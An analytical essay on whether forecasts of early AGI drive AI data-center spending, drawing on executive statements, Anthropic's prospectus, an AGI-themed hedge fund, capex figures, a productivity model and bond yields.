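A firm must order compute before knowing how much it will need, as a shop must buy stock before knowing how much it will sell. Operations researchers have a standard rule for this problem. Suppose a missing unit of compute costs the firm three times as much as an idle one. An extra unit is then worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it is above 25%, because at 25% the expected cost of ordering it equals the expected cost of leaving it out. So the firm orders at the 75th percentile of its demand forecast, the level that demand has a 25% chance of exceeding.

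A hypothetical firm considers five levels of demand equally likely: 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 units. Each idle unit costs the firm 1, and each unit it is short costs 3.

| Unit | Chance the firm needs it | Expected cost of leaving it out | Expected cost of ordering it | Order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–10th | 100% | 3.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 11th–20th | 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 21st–30th | 60% | 1.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
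| 31st–60th | 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 61st–120th | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |

The firm orders 60 units, twice its median forecast of 30. If an impressive new model then leads the firm to raise the 60-unit level to 100 and keep the other four levels unchanged, the order rises to 100 but the median stays at 30. Someone who tracked only the median forecast would see spending rise by two-thirds for no apparent reason.

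Raising the most extreme forecast from 120 to 500 would not change the firm's order, because the firm gives that case only a 20% chance. If the firm gave it more than a 25% chance, it would order the full amount for that case. A company could therefore build for early AGI while thinking it much more likely not to happen.

The size of the order depends as much on the relative costs of shortage and surplus as on the forecast. If the two were equally costly, the same firm would order 30 units. If an idle unit cost three times as much as a missing one, perhaps because a surplus could bankrupt the company, the firm would order 20. Two firms with the same views about AGI can therefore place orders that differ threefold.

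Published forecasts of AGI vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, report that some leaders of frontier labs expected AGI within one to four years, while models based on trends in compute put it in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task, a stricter standard, was 2047. A builder that takes all these forecasts seriously faces a wide range of possible demand, so how much it orders will depend heavily on which percentile of that range it plans for.

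The rule assumes a single all-or-nothing order. A firm that secures land and power now but buys chips later can wait for better information about the most expensive part. How long it can wait depends on the length of the queue for chips.

### What executives say about building too little

Mark Zuckerberg has argued that Meta should build for early superintelligence because being late is a bigger risk than overspending. In a September 2025 interview, he called it "quite possible" that AI is a bubble, according to Sherwood News, and said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate". But he saw more risk in building for superintelligence in five years if it turned out to be possible in three (Fortune, 2025). On an earnings call the next month, he told analysts that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more (Meta,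 2025). Meta would build early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", and if superintelligence took longer, it would use the extra compute in its core business.

In the terms of the rule, Zuckerberg was claiming that missing units cost a lot and idle ones fairly little. The second claim is weaker. If servers last about six years, a company that builds three years early will have used up half their life on its second-best purpose. Meta can at least use spare chips to improve its advertising and apps, and Zuckerberg said on a 2026 call that AI was already speeding up every major part of the core business (Meta, 2026).

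Late in 2025, Meta was deciding on what Zuckerberg later recalled as a check for "$100 billion, $200 billion", and he told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that "we haven't seen the models yet". Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, privately and repeatedly warned Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", as Wang recounts in Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Meta went ahead anyway, so its leaders must have thought that a shortage would cost even more, or that the chance of success was fairly good.

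Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the risk of too little compute was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of too much, according to CIOL. Either greater severity or greater likelihood would be enough to justify a larger order. He pointed to the limits that OpenAI was already placing on its users, which are evidence of present demand. But forecasts also drive part of the spending. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble* reports that Altman said OpenAI's spending "ahead of progress" might be more aggressive than any company's before it.

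Google's case for building doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Asked about an analyst's prediction that cheaper Chinese models would lead to massive losses on American data centers, she called it illogical to think that a company short of capacity could not earn a return on adding more. Her answer works for chips that arrive next month, but applying it to chips that arrive in 2028 assumes that the shortage will last, even though her competitors are all building to end it.

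These executives were all defending budgets to investors or the public, and each had a reason to make the spending sound prudent. Amodei similarly had a reason to make Anthropic look careful compared with rivals who, he said, were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

### Matching a rival without sharing its forecast

In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital around 2024, partner David Cahn asks how fast you would build if you controlled the only AI company in the world and knew that AI would be as transformational as the internet. He thinks you would take your time. You would wait for some revenue, see how the cooling systems performed, and put power plants in the right places. You would also avoid committing to several years of spending, because better models might make the buildings obsolete.

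Cahn argues that real companies don't wait to build because they have competitors. When Microsoft or Amazon spends more, the other has a motive to keep up. Scarcity adds to the pressure, since land and power that one company passes up will go to another. On this view, optimism about AI helps explain why companies build at all, but much of their speed comes from competition.

A firm that doubts short timelines can still spend as heavily as one that believes in them if its rival is building. Suppose the firm gives early AGI a 15% chance. If it builds heavily and AGI does not come, it wastes 10 units. If it waits and AGI does come, it loses 20 in delayed profits when its rival has also built little. When the rival has built heavily, it takes the firm's customers too, and the loss is 100. The expected loss from building is therefore 8.5, while the expected loss from waiting is 3 if the rival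 has built little and 15 if it has built heavily.

| Doubter's choice | Rival's choice | Cost if AGI comes early (15%) | Cost if it does not (85%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Build little | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | Build heavily | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Build heavily | Either | 0 | 10 | 8.5 |

The doubter's decision depends on how much its rival builds, even though its opinion of AGI stays the same. If the rival builds little, the doubter would need to put the chance of early AGI above 33% before building, so it waits. If the rival builds heavily, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the doubter builds. Anyone who took both companies' budgets as evidence of belief in early AGI would mistake the doubter for a believer.

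A firm can match a rival's spending only if it can survive a wrong forecast. When Amodei asked whether there was much gain for a lab in buying $1 trillion of compute a year rather than $300 billion, Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei agreed there was some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Cahn notes that only companies able to absorb large write-offs can afford the race, and suggests that this is partly why the cloud giants may overbuild, as a defense against weaker rivals.

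Cahn's thought experiment probably understates how much a forecast alone can motivate a company to build. A monopolist who expected AGI in three years would have good reason to hurry, because each year of delay would cost it a year of enormous profits. The cloud companies also had an existing business to defend, worth about $250 billion a year by Cahn's figure, so some of their escalation might have happened without any forecast of AGI. In a later essay, Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, he expected the AGI timeline to slip but found the big technology companies' appetite for capital spending "stronger than ever". This is consistent with rivalry or ordinary sales driving the spending, though it rests on his own reading of opinion in Silicon Valley. Cahn also invests in startups and argues that the cloud giants' overbuilding subsidizes startups, so his firm stands to gain from the race he describes.

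Even if competition affected only how fast data centers are built, it would matter a great deal to the feedback loop, because researchers who get a given amount of compute in 2027 instead of 2031 can run their experiments four years earlier. Building sooner also raises the total cost, because the builder has to replace its servers sooner.

### How the forecast reaches outside money

A lab that cannot pay for its compute out of sales uses projections to persuade others to pay. Anthropic told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, a projection Amodei described to Patel as "our attempt to do the best we can with investors". In November 2025, Altman projected that OpenAI's revenue would grow from about $20 billion a year to hundreds of billions by 2030. According to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*, he expected consumer devices, robotics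 and scientific discovery by AI to drive this growth, and OpenAI had not yet released any of the devices.

When most of a company's profits lie far in the future, its value depends heavily on when they start. An investor who requires a 15% annual return will pay about a third less for the same stream of profits if it begins three years later. A lab that persuades investors AGI will arrive three years sooner than they thought can sell the same share of itself for about 50% more and spend the extra money on compute.

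Shareholders don't always approve of this. Alphabet's stock fell more than 6% the day after the company raised its 2026 spending plan in July, according to Lake, but the company kept to the plan.

A lender may rely on a forecast of early AGI without making one itself. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $8 billion for a data center and shows the bank a 15-year lease signed by a frontier lab. The bank can ask whether the rent would cover the loan and whether the lab is likely to pay, without deciding when AGI will arrive. But if the lab needs new investment to pay its rent, and investors provide it because they expect AGI, the bank is relying on their forecast too. Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* describes something similar among suppliers, who expand because the big technology companies have agreed to bear the risk that demand falls short.

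A signed lease protects the bank against an ordinary dip in the data-center market, since the tenant must keep paying. It protects the bank much less if AI in general disappoints, because a lab that is the tenant might default just as other labs are giving up space, leaving the bank with a building that few others want. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, reports that the International Monetary Fund calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses value exactly when the promised revenue fails to appear.

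## What evidence shows that AGI forecasts moved capital?

Nobody can observe what an investor would have done without a forecast of early AGI. The most persuasive evidence therefore comes from people who control budgets and, when they commit money, give a belief about future AI as the reason.

Meta's decision in late 2025 to stake $100 billion or more on models that its leaders hadn't yet seen comes closest to showing that a forecast moved capital, since sales of those models can't have persuaded them. But Zuckerberg and Wang gave their account in 2026, after the models had come out, and people tend to remember better reasons for a decision once it has succeeded. The belief behind the decision was also narrower than a forecast of AGI. Meta needed its next models to be competitive, and someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have wanted that too.

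### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic included some of its expectations about future AI in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which it filed with American regulators on October 26. The November 10 version offered 825 million shares at $70–78 each. At the midpoint of that range, Anthropic would receive about $84.6 billion after costs from this sale and a private one alongside it, according to *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* (梁, 2026). That is more than Meta's entire capital spending in 2025.

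Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A week later, Anthropic added in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when AI calls for stronger safeguards, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic had not yet judged that any existing model met that definition, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*.

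The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from the October version. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop" and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same phrase for a future stage at which AI agents could build and train models. If Mowshowitz is right, people who buy the shares are paying for something very close to the feedback loop.

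The passages that Nolan, Rijo and Hunt report support a weaker claim, that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, perhaps soon. But Hunt also reports that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. The company could still gain a lot of speed with people in charge. It also has an ordinary business selling models, mostly to other companies. Mowshowitz calls the loop the "core" of the plan, but that is his judgment of how these parts fit together. If Anthropic fears losing to rivals that get there first, competition shapes its plan as much as a forecast does.

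The phrase "may imminently meet" in Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that its managers take the possibility seriously, and weaker evidence that they expect it. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than the same statements elsewhere, because managers are making legal representations to prospective investors. Anthropic had risked little by talking about catastrophe before, the site argues, and doing so had even helped it market itself as the careful lab. This is a fair point, but shareholders may sue over a risk that the company left out and seldom sue over one that it listed and that never arrived, so lawyers prefer to include everything.

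A prospectus also shows only what the seller thinks, but the price investors pay gives a hint about what they think. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in December 2025 and its annualized revenue at $47 billion the following May. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that investors then put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, so the valuation rose from roughly 18 times revenue to 21 times. Nearly all of the fivefold increase in valuation therefore matches the increase in revenue.

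This comparison is rough, because investors had agreed on the December valuation some months earlier, when sales were lower and the multiple was higher. It is also consistent with forecasts having influenced investors. Few companies keep a multiple of 20 while growing fivefold, and investors who paid it must have expected rapid growth to continue for years. The price alone doesn't show whether they expected that growth to come from AGI or from more companies buying AI much like today's. Altman's revenue projection for OpenAI has the same limitation, because it shows how OpenAI presented the investment, and investors may have bought for other reasons.

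### A fund that began as a forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. "By the end of the decade," he wrote, "we will have superintelligence" (quoted in Residual Research). He then founded an investment firm of the same name. The blogger kiankyars (2026) found in the firm's regulatory filings that its main fund first sold interests to investors on November 1, 2024. By March 2026 it had sold about $1.76 billion of interests to 93 investors. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

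This money is hard to explain without the forecast, because the essay came first, the fund had no record of returns when it opened, and its founder was known mainly for the essay. The forecast's influence on later investors is less certain. Residual Research reports that the fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 gained 6%. Many people would invest in a fund with those returns whatever they thought of superintelligence.

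So a forecast raised well over a billion dollars, but that doesn't show how much of the money built anything. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller rather than the company. At the end of 2025, according to a portfolio listing titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, more than a fifth of the firm's $3.91 billion in listed shares was in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for generating power on site. Other large holdings were Lumentum, which makes optical parts for networks, and the data-center companies Core Scientific and Applied Digital. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, describes the strategy as a bet on electricity suppliers and bitcoin miners. Miners already have sites with large power connections, and some are converting those sites to house AI chips.

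Buying these shares can help the buildout indirectly, because companies with higher share prices can raise money more cheaply. Smaller companies such as these may also need the money more than Amazon does. Still, all the money the main fund raised is less than 0.25% of what the five hyperscalers were due to spend in 2026.

Larger figures for the fund can mislead. It reported $13.68 billion of American holdings for the first quarter of 2026, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of this was put options, mostly on AI chip companies. A put option pays off when a share price falls. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares that the options covered, and the options themselves would have cost far less. The fund may have been protecting its other holdings, or it may have thought that chip shares had become too expensive, which someone can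 think while still expecting AGI by 2030. Either way, one of the best-known believers in short timelines held options that would pay off if shares fell in the companies whose chips AGI would run on.

At the end of July 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the fund "nearly blew up" days before its founder's wedding. Being right about AGI would not have kept the fund safe, because lenders and clients can force a fund to sell long before anyone knows whether its forecast was correct.

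### When timelines lengthened, spending kept rising

If forecasts of early AGI drive the buildout, spending should slow when people come to expect AGI later. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn thought the opposite was happening in 2025. He argued that only AGI could justify the data centers companies were then proposing, yet well-known researchers and executives seemed to be moving their AGI forecasts later. He said the probability of AGI implied by the spending was diverging from the probability scientists would give.

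His evidence was a few remarks. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training was dead. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In June 2025 Altman wrote of a "gentle singularity". The same month Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, forecast "a decade of agents" rather than AGI in 2027. Only Karpathy's remark gives a timeline. Sutskever was talking about a training method, and a gentle singularity could still come early. Of the three, Altman had the most say over new data centers, and in November 2025 he was still arguing that building too little was a greater risk than building too much.

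The mood did shift, though, and then shifted back. Amodei gave his even odds on a "country of geniuses" in February 2026, and in May his co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The table shows some of these forecasts alongside the five hyperscalers' capital spending.

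| Year | Prominent forecasts | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner: superintelligence by the end of the decade | $226 billion | +51% |
| 2025 | Karpathy: a decade of agents, instead of AGI in 2027 | $381 billion | +69% |
| 2026 | Amodei: 50/50 on a "country of geniuses" in one to three years; Clark: over 60% that AI trains its successor by the end of 2028 | $755 billion (forecast) | +98% |

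Spending grew faster each year, whether AGI forecasts were moving earlier or later. Mismatched accounting years make the acceleration in 2026 look larger than it is, but there is no sign that spending paused after the doubts of 2025.

Delays between decisions and payments make the comparison harder to interpret. Companies decided on some of their 2026 spending in 2024, when forecasts were bold, and on some of it in 2025. With only three yearly changes to explain, anyone can choose a delay that makes the forecasts fit the spending.

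Forecasts of early AGI became popular again in 2026, but they had no dramatic effect on spending that year either. Between June and October, the four largest spenders raised their 2026 spending plans by only 4–7%. Shortages and late deliveries may have held back companies that wanted to spend more, so a change of mind in the spring of 2026 would show up mainly in 2027 budgets. Amazon and Alphabet both expect large increases in 2027, but they also have customers waiting, which could explain the increases.

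Cahn's observation is good evidence that public opinion about AGI does not set the pace of spending from year to year, but it is weaker evidence about the builders' own forecasts. Firms that fear having too little computing capacity more than having too much will order enough for the earliest AGI dates they consider plausible. Those dates can stay the same even when the firms' central estimate becomes years later. A few months after Karpathy's remark, Zuckerberg was still building for the most optimistic cases, and he could do so without most researchers agreeing with him.

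Under this defense, any amount of spending could be attributed to somebody's optimistic scenario, so no change in published forecasts could count as evidence against the link between forecasts and spending. A fair test would require knowing which scenarios a company's own planners used and whether its orders fell when they dropped the most optimistic one.

### Other reasons to spend the same money

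At least four other factors could explain much of the buildout: revenue growth, rivalry, cheap capital and government policy. The circumstances in which companies would cut back depend on which factor is driving their spending, and each explanation is hard to reconcile with some of the facts.

| Main reason for the spending | Companies would cut back if | A fact it does not explain by itself |
|---|---|---|
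| Forecasts of early AGI | People who control budgets came to expect AGI later | Spending sped up after the doubts of 2025 |
| Revenue growth | Customers bought less | Meta's spending plans grew far faster than its sales |
| Rivalry | Competitors cut back first | Why the first company started building |
| Cheap capital | Lenders and shareholders demanded higher returns | Alphabet kept its plan after its shares fell more than 6% |
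| Government policy | Taxes rose or permits became harder to get | Why firms under the same rules raised spending by such different amounts |

Comparing companies is more informative than comparing years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all report by calendar year, so their plans from October 2026 can be compared with their 2025 spending. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 column uses the midpoint of each company's range.

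| Company | 2025 | 2026 plan | Increase | Latest yearly revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 220 | 67% | 39% (cloud business) |
| Meta | 72 | 140 | 94% | 26% (whole company) |
| Alphabet | 91 | 200 | 120% | 103% (cloud business) |

Cahn had placed Amazon among the companies building for wider use of existing AI, and Meta among those whose spending only AGI could explain. Meta's spending plans did grow faster than Amazon's in percentage terms, which is consistent with his view. But Alphabet's grew fastest of all, in a period when its managers hardly talked about superintelligence and its cloud sales were doubling. Between Amazon and Alphabet, the company with faster revenue growth also increased its spending more. Meta doesn't fit that pattern, because it nearly doubled its spending while sales grew 26%, and its chief executive talks the most about superintelligence. Three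 companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and better advertising may justify some of Meta's spending. Still, if the AGI forecast affects spending at any of the large companies, Meta is the most likely one.

The evidence from the labs is mixed. Amodei has some of the shortest timelines of anyone who approves a large budget, yet he told Fortune in December 2025, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Paying extra for immediate compute makes much more sense for serving customers who are already waiting than for preparing for AGI in 2028, although researchers may have used some of that compute too.

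Rivalry is hard to separate from demand because the same companies compete with and supply each other. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout as a threat to Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $121.3 billion of services from Google's cloud business, according to Rijo. Some of the data centers Google builds to compete with Anthropic may therefore run Anthropic's models.

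AGI forecasts can also affect the buildout through cheap capital and government policy. A lab may be able to raise money cheaply because its investors expect AGI. An official who expects AGI may approve a power line sooner, and Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, credits Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence" in Washington as well as Silicon Valley. An analysis that holds interest rates and policy constant would therefore miss part of the forecasts' effect.

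### What could narrow the gap

No one can settle the question by experiment, because that would require giving half of the world's technology companies a convincing forecast of AGI in 2028 and the other half one for 2045. Dated forecasts from the people who approve budgets would help, but they are rare. Amodei is unusual in giving odds and years. Zuckerberg mostly describes what other people expect, and the hyperscalers' finance chiefs publish spending plans without a date for AGI.

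The existing forecasts come from people with something to gain. Fortune (2026) noted that *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, came out just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company was also urging an industry-wide pause, which is unlikely to attract investors, so its motives were probably mixed. Investment can also influence forecasts. An executive who has already committed $100 billion has a strong incentive to speak confidently about AGI afterward, and an outsider may mistake that speech for the cause of the spending.

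Asset prices can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what people say. In an event study, researchers compare an asset's price just before and just after a piece of news, assuming that little else changed in between. Mowshowitz describes a small case in which traders in prediction markets marked Anthropic's value down by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out in October, so they were evidently watching sales. He thought the drop was small because the traders already knew that the company had been through a difficult period.

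A matching test for forecasts needs a day on which the only news is about future AI. Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 would be a poor choice because the company published its warning about accelerating progress together with a quarterly loss and a new total for its compute commitments. Clark's May forecast would be better if researchers compared shares that should gain a lot from early AGI with shares that should gain only from ordinary cloud sales. This would measure the forecast's effect on share prices, but researchers would still have to show that companies built more because of it.

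A survey could test more directly how AGI forecasts affect investment decisions. Researchers could show each investor one of several AGI dates, chosen at random, and ask how much they would put into the same data center. Randomizing the date would separate its effect from that of the investors' other beliefs. But the answers would still be hypothetical, and investors who have just read that AGI is coming in 2028 may commit more in a survey than they would with their clients' money.

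## What future do the spending and the asset prices imply?

A company's budget is evidence of what its managers expect, even if they never predict when AGI will arrive. Unless the five hyperscalers are wasting their money, they must expect AI to earn far more than it did in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more. Bond investors also have money at stake, and several economists have studied interest rates for signs of what those investors expect from AI.

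### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter's model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In both, output depends on capital and productivity. Productivity in the AI sector normally stays level, but each year it has some chance of jumping. Productivity here covers anything that lets the same data center earn more, including customers finding new uses for it, so it can double without AI models becoming twice as capable.

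Firms choose their capital a year ahead, before they know whether a jump is coming. They keep adding to it until they expect one more dollar of capital to earn just enough to cover wear and tear and the return their investors require. The amount they want is

K* = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α)), where Ω = (1 − p) + p·exp((1 − α)ξ).

K* is the AI sector's desired capital and z is its current productivity. Capital's share of income, α, is one third. The required return, r, is 15% a year, and the share of capital that wears out each year, δ, is 25%. The chance that productivity jumps next year is p, and a jump multiplies productivity by exp(ξ).

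Desired capital rises in proportion to current productivity. It also rises with Ω, which captures the value of being ready for a jump in productivity and equals 1 if there is no chance of a jump. The table uses the formula to show how much AI capital the firms would want after 2027, depending on the chance they saw of productivity multiplying by another 2.7 the next year.

| Chance of a further jump | Desired AI capital | Compared with no chance |
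|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,670 billion | – |
| 4% | $1,760 billion | +6% |
| 10% | $1,910 billion | +14% |
| 25% | $2,290 billion | +37% |
| 50% | $2,970 billion | +78% |

So a forecast can raise investment a great deal in this model before anything about the technology has changed.

Wachter and Wachter infer the size of the productivity jump from the spending. They assume that the $155 billion the firms spent in 2022 only replaced capital that wore out, which implies that the firms had $620 billion of capital. If productivity then multiplied by 2.7, the firms would want about $1,670 billion of capital. Reaching that level would take $1,050 billion of new capital and $155 billion of replacements in the first year, then about $417 billion a year in replacements for three more years. The total is about $2,450 billion, which matches the firms' actual and forecast spending for 2024–27. The required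 return doesn't affect the answer, because it is the same before and after the jump.

Three quarters of that money comes from the forecasts for 2026 and 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied jump would be about 2.4. Wachter and Wachter get 2.2 if they assume 15% of the capital wears out each year instead of 25%. They also treat all the 2022 spending as AI investment, and excluding Amazon's warehouses would raise the estimate. For individual companies, they get 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base.

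### How much growth the model adds

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI productivity has a 50% chance of jumping again in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030, each time by the same factor of 2.7. This gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | AI's share of output | Added GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

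The paper's abstract puts the GDP added on top of ordinary growth at 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, but its introduction gives about 40 for the singularity scenario. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the difference, but it follows from their equations. The 58-point figure applies if firms have already installed all the capital they want. Elsewhere in the paper, firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year, because power connections and factories take time. On that path, the AI sector would have only about a third of its eventual capital in 2030, and GDP would be about 40% higher. The lower figure is therefore the better one for 2030, and the GDP gain would reach 58% some years later.

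Only the first jump comes from the spending data. By itself, it adds about 5% to GDP, or 0.8 percentage points a year over seven years. That is already far above some estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in total over a decade. But AI could produce 8% of an economy's output without AGI.

The rest of the range depends on the 50% chances that Wachter and Wachter assume. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will come, and chose the two years because industry forecasts cover them. They describe the resulting range as consistent with the variety of those forecasts, although the boldest ones lie beyond it. The singularity scenario therefore can't independently confirm the forecasts, and anyone who cites it as evidence of what investors expect from AGI is largely repeating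 the industry's forecasts.

They use share prices to set the annual chance of a jump after 2030 at 4%. In May 2026 the S&P 500 paid a dividend of about 1% of its price. If investors require an 8% return, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. A jump of 2.7 times about once every 25 years would produce that growth in the AI sector. This is the weakest step, because it applies a growth rate for the whole stock market to one sector. The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks, through which American companies return a lot of cash, so the required growth may be lower.

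Amodei's forecast goes beyond all three scenarios. Wachter and Wachter interpret his "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion of output, about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump. Reaching it would take about three more jumps. Wachter and Wachter's formula implies that if the hyperscalers were confident of that future, they would be building far more than they are.

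### What the spending cannot tell apart

Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending through 2027 as a response to a jump that has already happened. They set the chance of further jumps at about zero until 2028, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic because firms may already be building for advances they expect. If they are, the past jump must have been smaller than the model implies. Under their formula, several combinations of the past jump's size and the chance of further jumps would justify the same spending.

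| Productivity gain so far | Further gain that firms think possible | Chance they give it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | none | 0% |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 50% |
| none | 4.9 times | 50% |

Demand would drive most of the spending in the first row, while the spending in the last row would be purely a bet on the future. Judging which row is closest to the truth requires evidence beyond total spending, such as sales and contracts.

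The calculation also assumes that the firms, taken together, are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why they might be. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were in the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s. Or each firm may invest as if it will win the race, so that together they build more than the market can support. In this model, the doubter who gives early AGI a 15% chance but builds to match a rival would look like a firm that had seen AI productivity jump. Conversely, if managers are unusually cautious or hold back to protect a monopoly, they expect more from AI than their spending implies.

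### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, infer expectations about AI from the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise long-term real rates.

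The standard formula for this is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing they are to consume more in one year and less in another. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience and adds to ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI, in the case where it goes well, as technology that raises growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the formula gives an interest rate of 31%.

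As evidence for the link, they compare yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before higher growth. They also find a link in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. But growth in these data never comes close to 30%, so applying the results to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

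Chow and colleagues prefer bond prices to share prices as evidence of what investors expect, because the prospect of advanced AI could move share prices in either direction. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today.

In the blog post that came before the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026 the American 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, according to Halperin in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but within the normal historical range. Halperin takes it to mean that markets do not expect transformative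 AI soon "with any strong degree of confidence".

That caution is warranted, because a modest chance of transformative AI would barely move a 30-year yield. Suppose growth is 1% a year, and investors see some chance that it will jump to 30% in five years and stay there. With the same ρ and σ as before, real yields would be as follows.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
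|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 16.5% | 26.2% |

A bond pays the same amount whatever happens. If growth explodes, its owners will be so rich that the payment hardly matters to them, so they value the bond almost entirely for the futures in which growth doesn't explode. A 20% chance of an explosion therefore lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about a fifth, which adds only 0.7 percentage points to its yield. The yield in March 2026 is consistent with a one-in-five chance of explosive growth, but hard to reconcile with near-certainty about it.

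The yield doesn't show that investors see such a chance either, since other forces move it. Halperin attributes much of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. Companies that borrow to build data centers also push rates up, and he mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Part of any rise could come from the buildout itself, even if bond buyers had no opinion about AGI.

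The theory also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to people in the future, since otherwise interest rates would not rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a related point, that new goods could keep people wanting more money however rich they become. If AI produces a treatment that adds decades to life, people may save more to afford it. Greater uncertainty about future income also encourages saving and lowers rates.

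### What happened to yields when new models came out

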